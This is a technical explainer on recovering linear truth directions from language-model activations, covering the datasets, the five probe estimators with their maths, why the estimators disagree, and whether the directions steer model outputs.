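# Linear truth directions in large language models: whether they can be recovered, and why estimators disagree

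## What is a truth direction, and what counts as recovering one?

A truth direction is a vector in a language model's internal activation space along which true and false statements separate. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Researchers have repeatedly found that a weighted sum of these numbers, taken while a model processes a sentence such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", largely predicts whether the sentence is true. The weights are the direction. If one set of weights worked for every subject and phrasing, an outsider could check what a model represents as true without relying on what it writes. Researchers disagree about whether such a set exists, partly because different procedures for computing the weights produce different vectors, and partly because they have used "finding a truth direction" to mean several different things.

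### Activations

A language model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a chain of layers, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe in two steps: attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network (an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the result is a running sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research:

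$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector halfway through the layer, after attention has added its output. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and one token of one input. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model common in this literature, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, each a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

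Most studies keep only the activations at the full stop. Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also had an experimental reason for this choice. They gave a model the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same sentence about Toronto. The replacements that shifted the model's output towards "TRUE" included those at the end of the statement and at its full stop.

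### Scoring an activation

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its dot product with one vector. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) defines the score as $w \cdot (h - \mu)$, where $h$ is the activation at a given layer, $\mu$ is the mean activation of the training statements, and $w$ is the truth direction at that layer. A logistic function turns the score into a probability. The procedure that produces $w$ is the estimator, and estimators differ a good deal.

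A concept can lie along any direction in the residual stream, not just along one of its 4,096 coordinates, because the arithmetic of the residual stream gives the coordinate axes no special role. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts do lie along such directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

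Accuracy and AUROC are both common measures of a direction's success, and they can differ widely for the same probe. Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, and it needs no threshold. Suppose half the statements in a new dataset are true, and all of them score much higher than the old ones did because the sentences are longer. The true statements may still all outscore the false ones, for an AUROC of 1.0, while the old threshold labels everything true and accuracy is 50%.

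An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the ordering is almost perfect but reversed. Very low accuracy on balanced data means the same thing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a reanalysis of published probing results, reports an accuracy of 0.07 for a probe fitted on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y" in a 13-billion-parameter model. The same probe would be right 93% of the time if its sign were flipped.

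Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance, even though the directions are more than 70 degrees apart.

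Two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still classify a dataset identically. For example, if true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly. But on a second dataset, with true statements at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1), the direction (1, 0) still has an AUROC of 1, while (0, 1) has an AUROC of 0. Classification on the first dataset could not have revealed this difference. Marks and Tegmark suggest that something similar happens with sentences about cities, where one feature tracks truth, another tracks how closely the city and country are associated, and the two agree only when the sentence doesn't contain "not".

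### Which truth

"Truth" has a narrow meaning in most of this work. Marks and Tegmark restrict it to the factuality of simple, unambiguous, uncontroversial declarative statements. A question with an answer attached ("What country is Paris in? France") has no truth value under their definition. They also exclude insincere opinions and false sentences that a model writes because it was instructed to.

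Because the labels come from the world rather than the model, a probe that exactly matched the model's mistaken view of an obscure fact would count as wrong. Researchers therefore prefer facts that the model has almost certainly learned. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this restriction but point out that true statements about well-settled facts also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online, so accuracy on such facts cannot show which of these three properties a probe has found.

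Statement truth, in this sense, is a property of text that the model receives, while answer correctness is a property of text that it produces. Honesty concerns the relation between a model's output and what the model internally represents. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can be honest when it says so, even though its answer is incorrect. A model instructed to deceive can also give a correct answer by mistake.

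Poulis and colleagues distinguish between input and output and study only input. Other papers mix the two. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which is about selecting among a model's answers, cites work on both statement-truth directions and honesty directions as background. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, places its findings between the proponents and the sceptics of linear truth, whose dispute has largely been about single statements. A probe that detects false sentences in a prompt may or may not detect a model's own errors, and only a test on those errors can show whether it does.

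### Origins

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes began in image recognition, where Alain and Bengio trained them on the activations of vision networks. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues applied linear probes to truth without using labels. They wrote out each yes–no question with both answers and searched for a direction that assigns the two versions opposite truth values, a method they named contrast-consistent search (CCS). Their ten datasets ranged from film-review sentiment to common-sense reasoning. Averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

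Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), used plain statements instead. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small non-linear network on the activations from five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. A few months later, Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), fitted linear probes to individual attention heads, the parallel units inside each attention step. They then shifted activations in the heads where the probes were most accurate to make the model's answers more truthful.

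Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts reduced the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's method from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Herrmann and Levinstein later used this result to argue that accuracy alone cannot identify a belief. Marks and Tegmark responded by making the test material much simpler and varying it in a controlled way.

### The statements

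Their datasets are now standard in the field. The sentences in each curated dataset all follow one template, and the datasets differ in subject and grammar.

| Dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `cities` | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
| `neg_cities` | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | true |
| `sp_en_trans` | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | false |
| `neg_sp_en_trans` | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | true |
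| `larger_than` | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| `smaller_than` | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | true |
| `cities_cities_conj` | It is the case both that the city of Tokyo is in Japan and that the city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false |
| `cities_cities_disj` | It is the case either that the city of Tokyo is in Japan or that the city of Hanoi is in Poland. | true |

Marks and Tegmark took care to remove giveaways from their datasets. For the false sentences in `cities`, they drew each wrong country in proportion to its frequency among the true sentences, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be disproportionately true. The number sets use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten, which gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that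 half of the conjunctions are true.

The precautions seem to have worked within each dataset. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a classifier given only the wording and no model activations scores close to chance on most of the truth datasets when training and test items come from the same dataset.

Marks and Tegmark also borrowed three less curated datasets as harder tests: company facts from Azaria and Mitchell; `common_claim_true_false`, which contains claims generated by GPT-3 and labelled by people; and `counterfact_true_false`, a large set of factual-recall sentences. Some of these statements have dubious labels, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is labelled "true". A last set, `likely`, consists of nonfactual text that ends in either a very probable or an improbable token. It is used to check that a truth probe isn't merely detecting plausible text.

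Researchers still use the curated sets on much newer models. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, fits its truth direction to Qwen3-32B using 354 sentences from each of four sets: city statements, Spanish translations, and the negations of both.

### Separation, transfer and use

Claims to have recovered a truth direction rest on tests of very different strength. The weakest test is separation, which requires the direction to distinguish true from false statements among held-out items from the dataset that produced it. The items must be held out because, with 354 statements in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the training items perfectly, even if the labels are random.

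Success on held-out items shows that the activations contain a real regularity. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) traced it to the model's training by fitting four types of probe to Llama-3.1-8B's activations for statements about animals. With the trained weights, all four probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out items, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 when the weights were random. This control doesn't show what the regularity is. When every sentence follows one template, a probe can succeed on held-out items by tracking anything that coincides with truth in that template.

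Transfer is a harder test, because the direction has to work, unchanged, on a dataset with a different subject or grammatical form. Herrmann and Levinstein divide this requirement into coherence and uniformity. Coherence requires the readings for a sentence, its negation, its rewordings and its combinations with other sentences to be consistent. Uniformity requires the same way of decoding to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. A direction can transfer to a distant dataset but fail on a closely related one. In the comparison by *How High Is 0.6?*, probes fitted on both number sets reach 0.97 on Spanish translations, while the 0.07 between "larger" and "smaller" comes from the same comparison. A claim of transfer is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the datasets used for both fitting and testing.

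Even perfect transfer would not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov raised this problem for probes in general in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), noting that a probe is separate from the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that probes can succeed even on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

The strongest standard is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. To test this, researchers shift the activations of a false statement along the direction and check whether the model now labels the statement true. Marks and Tegmark express the effect as a fraction of the normal gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statement as it treats true ones. Directions that classified statements almost equally well differed widely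 on this scale. A large effect is good evidence of causal influence, though Barez and colleagues caution that such a shift may change several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

A direction can meet one of these standards without meeting the one before or after it. Marks and Tegmark estimated directions from the `likely` dataset, which contains no true or false statements. These directions classified statements poorly, but some of them substantially changed the model's verdicts.

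## How does each estimator turn activations into a direction?

Most truth directions in this literature come from one of five estimators. Difference of means, logistic regression and the covariance-adjusted direction need statements labelled true or false. Principal component analysis of paired differences and contrast-consistent search (CCS) need only pairs of related texts. All five take the activations at one layer and one token and return a single vector $w$. But each optimises something different, and they agree only under conditions that rarely hold for a dataset of a few hundred sentences.

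Statement $i$ has activation $h_i$ and label $y_i$, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The mean activations of the true and false statements are $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and their difference is $\Delta\mu = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. The within-class covariance $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label. It is the covariance of the activations, pooled across both classes, after subtracting each activation's class mean. For a direction $w$, the variance of the scores $w \cdot h_i$ within a class is $w^\top \Sigma w$.

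### Difference of means

$$w = \Delta\mu$$

This estimator has no penalty to choose, no optimiser and no random starting point, so anyone who starts from the same activations gets the same vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with logistic regression, which fits all the individual activations, whereas this estimator depends only on the centres of the two classes.

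The estimator assumes that everything other than truth averages out. A sentence about Baghdad differs from one about Hanoi in many ways, but if each city appears equally often in true and false sentences, those differences cancel in the subtraction. If the true sentences are longer on average, the effect of length doesn't cancel and becomes part of $w$.

Classifying with a direction also requires a threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* sets it midway between the scores of the two class means, while Marks and Tegmark subtract the overall mean from the activations and set the threshold at zero. The first study uses the difference of means as a control. This probe has no penalty, so comparing it with a penalised logistic probe gives some indication of whether the penalty helps.

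The difference of means also has a special role in erasure, the removal of a concept from activations. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that if two classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor of the label does better than a constant guess under any convex loss. A projection that removes a single direction can therefore keep every linear probe from doing better than a constant guess only if that direction is $\Delta\mu$.

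### Logistic regression

Logistic regression chooses $w$ and an intercept $b$ so that the probabilities $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$ match the labels, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function:

$$\min_{w,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term is the L2 penalty, with strength $\alpha$, which keeps $w$ short. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero shows what the solution is made of:

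$$w = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, h_i$$

The probe's direction is a sum of the statements' activations, each weighted by the probe's error on that statement. True statements have positive weights and false ones negative weights, and if the intercept isn't penalized, the two sets of weights are equal in total size. The direction is therefore again a mean of true activations minus a mean of false ones, but both means give more weight to the statements with the largest errors.

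Logistic probes with different penalties are in effect different estimators, because $\alpha$ determines how much more the borderline statements count than the easy ones. Under a very heavy penalty, $w$ is close to zero and every statement gets nearly the same probability. The weights are then nearly equal within each class, and the direction is approximately the difference of means. As the penalty weakens, the easy statements lose weight and the borderline ones increasingly determine $w$.

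The penalty also depends on the units of the coordinates. Many researchers standardise the activations first, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. To return to the original coordinates, they must divide each fitted coefficient by that standard deviation, as *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does before it compares directions. Converting back doesn't undo the effect of standardising on the penalty, because the penalty was applied in the standardised coordinates.

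That study also measured how much each estimator depends on its sample. It split the data by topic into two halves, in twenty ways, and compared the directions from each half. For English text at the last token in one model, the agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for the logistic weights. The difference of means also had higher agreement in most other conditions, though some of the gaps were within the margin of error. A low cosine similarity between two logistic directions may therefore be partly due to sampling noise.

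Marks and Tegmark object to logistic regression for a different reason, one that would apply even with unlimited data. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. As the unrelated feature varies between statements, it also shifts the activations along the truth direction. Logistic regression reduces this interference by tilting $w$ away from the unrelated feature, which makes $w$ a better classifier but moves it off the truth direction. The difference of means still points along the truth direction, provided the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes.

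### The covariance-adjusted direction

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

This is the direction of linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It maximises the squared gap between the two mean scores relative to the variance of the scores within a class:

$$\frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate of $\Delta\mu$ by its variance, so noisy coordinates count for less. If they are correlated, a coordinate that carries no information about truth can get a large weight, because subtracting it cancels noise in a coordinate that does carry information.

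The formula assumes that activations for true and false statements have the same covariance. In practice the two covariances differ, and researchers pool them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) weights each covariance by its class's share of the examples.

The covariance adjustment also assumes that new data will have the same covariance as the training data. Marks and Tegmark therefore use it only when the test statements come from the dataset that produced the direction, and use the plain difference of means for every other dataset. They call the adjusted version the IID ("independent and identically distributed") mass-mean probe because of this restriction.

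### The first principal component of paired differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *Representation Engineering* (2023) uses it to find a direction for a concept such as truthfulness. The method puts each text into a template with an instruction to consider how truthful the text is, and records the model's activation at the last token. It then pairs the activations, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, and runs PCA on the differences. The first principal component is the direction, called the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough.

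For a process such as honesty, the method runs the same instruction and response twice, once with a prompt that calls for honesty and once with a reference prompt, and records an activation at every token of the response. The differences between the paired activations all run in the same direction. Standard PCA would subtract their mean, which is the gap the researcher is looking for. The method therefore multiplies every second difference by −1 so that the gap appears as variation.

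Suppose each pair contains one true and one false statement, in random order. The difference is then $\pm(\Delta\mu + e)$, where $e$ is everything else that distinguishes the two. If $C$ is the covariance of $e$, the first principal component is the unit vector that maximises

$$(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2 + w^\top C\, w$$

PCA adds the variance along each direction, while the covariance-adjusted estimator divides by it. The principal component therefore tilts toward noisy directions and the covariance-adjusted direction tilts away from them, so the two can lie on opposite sides of $\Delta\mu$.

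$C$ is small when the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept, because their shared features cancel in the subtraction and the gap dominates. *Representation Engineering* reports better results with such pairs. PCA doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", so the researcher needs some labels or other outside information to set the sign.

### CCS

CCS also uses unlabeled pairs, but it selects a direction by logical consistency instead of variance. Each pair holds the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question such as "Is 22+59=237?", an example from Burns and colleagues. The activations of the two versions are $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, where the plus sign marks the "Yes" version whether or not "Yes" is the correct answer.

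The two versions differ most obviously in the answer word, so the next step removes that difference. The method subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". This removes anything the "Yes" versions all share, and likewise for the "No" versions. The difference between true and false answers remains as long as "Yes" is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If "Yes" were always right in a dataset, this step would remove that difference too.

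The probe then assigns each normalised activation a probability, $p = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h + b)$, and two losses shape it:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2$$

CCS minimises the average of their sum over all pairs. The consistency loss requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. On its own it would accept a probe that always returned 0.5, which is why the confidence loss is there to push the smaller probability towards zero. The confidence loss alone would accept a probe that called both versions false. A few values show how the two work together:

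| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so CCS finds an axis without determining which end means true. Burns and colleagues report the accuracy for whichever labelling scores higher on the test set, and they suggest that conjunctions could identify the true end without labels. CCS answers a question by averaging $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and checking whether the result is above 0.5.

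CCS can reach different solutions depending on where it starts, whereas penalised logistic regression has a single best solution. Burns and colleagues run CCS ten times from random directions and keep the run with the lowest loss. When they test transfer, they keep the direction fixed but normalise each dataset separately, so the centring uses unlabelled examples from the new dataset. A probe with a fixed threshold lacks this advantage.

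CCS assumes that few features other than truth flip between the two versions of a question in this consistent way. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) disputes this, arguing that the most prominent feature left after normalisation may not be knowledge.

Burns and colleagues also tried PCA on the normalised differences, and it was almost as accurate as CCS. But they saw a weakness in PCA because stretching a network's activations along one axis would change the first principal component, even if the next layer compensated and the network's behaviour stayed the same. Their alternative searches for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, by minimising the variance within the clusters relative to the total variance. This is similar to Fisher's discriminant, but without labels.

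### When logistic regression and the covariance adjustment agree

Logistic regression and the covariance-adjusted direction look like quite different procedures, but in one idealised case they give the same answer. Suppose the activations of true statements follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\theta$, those of false statements follow one with mean $-\theta$, and both have covariance $\Sigma$. Marks and Tegmark show that logistic regression on unlimited data then finds a vector proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$. The proof changes coordinates so that the problem becomes symmetric:

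1. Multiply every activation by $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$. This is known as whitening. Each class becomes a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction, and the centres move to $W\theta$ and $-W\theta$.
2. Two equal round clouds look the same from every side of the line that joins their centres. Nothing can tilt the best direction away from that line, so logistic regression returns $W\theta$.
3. A direction $u$ in the new coordinates gives an activation the score $u \cdot (Wh)$, which equals $(Wu) \cdot h$. Going back to the original coordinates therefore means multiplying by $W$ once more, and $W W\theta = \Sigma^{-1}\theta$.

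The covariance-adjusted direction is the difference of means in whitened coordinates. Bayes' rule gives the same direction. If the activations of true and false statements follow two Gaussians with equal covariance, the log-odds that a statement is true are a linear function of its activation $h$ with slope $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. Logistic regression also models the log-odds as a linear function of $h$. On such data, no score has a higher AUROC than these log-odds.

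The published theorem fixes the vector's length at 1. But a limit on length acts much like a penalty, and the two directions coincide in general only when the length is not limited.

Real activations are not Gaussian. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word of a statement sometimes cluster by that word, so that sentences ending in "China" group together whether or not they are true. This is another reason to read activations at the full stop instead. The requirement of unlimited data is even less realistic.

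### Fewer examples than dimensions

Subtracting the two class means from 354 activations with 4,096 coordinates each leaves vectors that span at most 352 dimensions. The estimated within-class variance is zero in the other 3,744, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse and $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is undefined.

Logistic regression without a penalty has a related problem. With so few training statements, some direction $w$ almost always separates them perfectly. Making $w$ longer then moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so the loss keeps shrinking and never reaches a minimum.

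The length grows without limit, but the direction settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin separator, the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. With labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$ and no intercept, it solves

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot h_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

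As $w$ grows, each statement's share of the gradient falls exponentially with its distance from the boundary. Eventually only the closest statements, the support vectors, influence the direction, so a handful of statements can determine it even when the training set contains hundreds.

Few trained probes reach the maximum-margin direction. After $t$ steps, a probe's distance from it is typically of order $1/\log t$, so a thousand times more steps may bring the probe only modestly closer. Gradient descent that starts from $w = 0$ on centred activations takes its first step along the difference of means. Stopping early therefore leaves the probe somewhere between the difference of means and the maximum-margin direction, much as a regularization penalty would.

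Soudry and colleagues note that the result is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different separator. The common shortcut of adding the intercept as an extra coordinate also changes the separator, because the margin then depends on the size of the intercept. They also cite Rosset and colleagues, who showed earlier that penalised logistic regression reaches the same maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero, but not at any fixed penalty.

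### From one direction to the other

A standard repair for the missing inverse is to add a constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. Sadeghi and Becker use this to define a continuous family of directions:

$$w(\lambda) \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The formula divides the component of $\Delta\mu$ along each principal axis of $\Sigma$ by $e_k + \lambda$, where $e_k$ is the within-class variance along that axis. Components along axes with variance far below $\lambda$ all get about the same weight, and those along axes with variance far above $\lambda$ get much less. When $\lambda$ is very large, every component shrinks by about the same factor, so $w(\lambda)$ points in nearly the same direction as the difference of means. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $w(\lambda)$ approaches the covariance-adjusted direction if $\Sigma$ has an inverse.

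Sadeghi and Becker show that if $\Sigma$ has no inverse, the small-$\lambda$ limit is instead the part of $\Delta\mu$ that lies outside the span of the within-class variation. All the true training statements then have the same score, and all the false ones share a different score. This direction separates the training set perfectly, but only because it is orthogonal to every direction in which the training statements happened to vary within their class. It coincides with the maximum-margin separator (with a free intercept) if every training statement is equally close to that separator's boundary.

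A researcher could instead use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma$ only along axes with nonzero variance. The resulting vector lies in the span of the within-class variation. The small-$\lambda$ limit is orthogonal to that span, so two papers could compute a "covariance-adjusted direction" from the same activations and report vectors with a cosine similarity of zero.

The same value of $\lambda$ has different effects in different models, so Sadeghi and Becker measure it in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate, which is about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. At $\lambda = \tau$, the estimated covariance gets the same weight as one with the same total variance spread equally over all directions.

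Penalised logistic regression belongs to the same family in the Gaussian case. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero, with unlimited data and a free intercept, gives

$$w \propto \left(\Sigma + \frac{\alpha}{\overline{p(1-p)}}\, I\right)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all statements. The penalty plays the part of $\lambda$. Choosing a penalty strength for a logistic probe therefore amounts, at least roughly, to choosing a point between the covariance-adjusted direction and the difference of means, whether or not the researcher thinks of it in that way.

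### Filters and patterns

The two ends of the family also serve different purposes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) drew this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, while a pattern describes how the signal shows up in the data.

In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the brain signal, so the filter is $(1, -1)$. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because the brain signal is present only in the first sensor. Treating the filter's weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly place the signal in both sensors.

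The mismatch can be larger. In another of their examples, the class means differ by 3 in the first channel and not at all in the second, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and adding the second channel, which is uninformative on its own, raises the correlation to 0.92.

For a single direction, a filter can be turned into its pattern by multiplying it by $\Sigma_h$, the covariance of all the activations with both classes together. The result lists how strongly each coordinate varies with the probe's score. Sadeghi and Becker apply this to the covariance-adjusted direction. With a share $\pi$ of true statements, $\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, and so

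$$\Sigma_h\, \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu$$

The bracket is just a number, so the covariance-adjusted direction is a filter and the difference of means is its pattern. A low cosine similarity between these directions doesn't mean that they correspond to different concepts. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which is about conflicting instructions rather than truth, found three geometrically distinct directions by applying difference of means, the covariance adjustment and logistic regression to the same activations.

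Haufe and colleagues tested how well filters and patterns recover a known signal in 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. The filters, which are the classifiers' weights, had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, depending on the penalty. Converting the filters into patterns raised the correlations to 0.96 to 0.99. The filters also varied much more between datasets than the patterns did, because filters depend on the noise, which differed between datasets. Adding a penalty made the filters look more like the signal but did not turn them into patterns.

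If two signals tend to occur together, the pattern for one includes the other. A difference of means from a set of true and false sentences therefore contains the pattern of truth plus whatever else correlated with truth in those sentences. The distinction also doesn't determine which vector to add to the activations when steering. Sadeghi and Becker use it to explain why the best classifier might steer poorly, but that prediction has to be tested on the model's output.

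### A worked example

A two-coordinate example shows the effect of these choices. Suppose the means of true and false statements differ by 2 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so $\Delta\mu = (2, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The second coordinate is a nuisance feature that carries no information about truth by itself but shares most of its noise with the first.

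The separation between the two classes along a direction $w$ is

$$d' = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

This is the gap between the mean scores, in units of the within-class standard deviation. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the difference between a random true score and a random false score has a mean of $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ and a variance of $2\,w^\top \Sigma w$. The chance that it is positive is therefore

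$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table below gives the result for four directions, first on data like the training data and then on new data in which the covariance has changed from 0.8 to −0.8. The principal component assumes that each true statement is paired with a random false one.

| Direction | $w$ proportional to | Angle from $\Delta\mu$ | AUROC, covariance 0.8 | AUROC, covariance −0.8 |
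|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component of differences | (1, 0.35) | 19° | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| $w(\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1$ | (1, −0.4) | −22° | 0.975 | 0.85 |
| $w(\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 0$ | (1, −0.8) | −39° | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The covariance-adjusted direction, in the last row, subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first. On the original data, this cancels shared noise, so the within-class variance of the score falls from 1 to 0.36 while the gap stays at 2, and $d'$ rises from 2 to 3.33. When the covariance flips, the same subtraction adds noise, so the variance rises to 2.92 and $d'$ drops to 1.17. The ranking of the directions reverses on the new data, and the principal component, which leaned towards the shared noise, now has the highest $d'$.

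The difference of means gets the same score both times only because the nuisance feature has the same average in both classes, so the equal scores don't show that it is safer on unfamiliar data. Suppose the feature also shifts the means in the training data, so that $\Delta\mu = (2, 1.6)$, with the covariance still 0.8. The difference of means then points 39 degrees away from the first coordinate. The covariance-adjusted direction points exactly along that coordinate, because the second coordinate adds no information about the class once the first is known. On data of this kind, the difference of means scores 0.91 and the covariance-adjusted direction scores 0.92.

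Suppose the nuisance feature changes sign in the new data, which reverses both its covariance with the first coordinate and its shift in the means. The difference of means falls to 0.80, while the covariance-adjusted direction stays at 0.92. Marks and Tegmark suspect an association between city and country in sentences about cities. That association would shift the means in this way, and "not" would reverse the shift.

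## Does the direction that classifies best also change the model's answers?

The direction that best separates true from false statements tends to change the model's output less than the plain difference of means computed from the same activations. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns makes this plausible, since a filter can get its accuracy from coordinates that only cancel noise. The size of the gap depends on the model, the texts, and how far the experimenter moves the activations along each direction. The early comparisons did not hold that distance constant.

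### Where to intervene

Intervening on a model requires choosing a location as well as a direction. Marks and Tegmark found the location by activation patching, in the experiment where they replaced activations for Chicago with those for Toronto. Their prompt gave two other statements about cities before the one about Chicago, each followed by the verdict TRUE or FALSE. After each swap, they recorded the difference between the log probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next verdict.

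In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the swaps had a large effect in three places. The first was the city's name, where the activations probably encode which city it is. The second was the statement's last word and its full stop, where a group of activations seems to summarise the whole statement. The third was the end of the prompt, where late activations already decode to words such as "true" and so contain the verdict. Marks and Tegmark estimated their directions from the last layer of the second group (layer 15 in the 13B model) and later intervened on the whole group.

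The 7B model showed the same summarising pattern. The 70B model showed it for cities but not for Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark tested their interventions on translations, so there is less evidence for their choice of where to intervene in the largest model.

### The estimators as classifiers

Marks and Tegmark fitted logistic regression and the difference of means to statements about cities or numbers, with and without their opposites, and tested the resulting directions on the other datasets. They fitted CCS only to the datasets with opposites, because it needs paired statements. In the 13B and 70B models, the three estimators transferred about equally well. With each estimator, a probe fitted to the number statements and their opposites correctly classified over 95% of the statements about translations.

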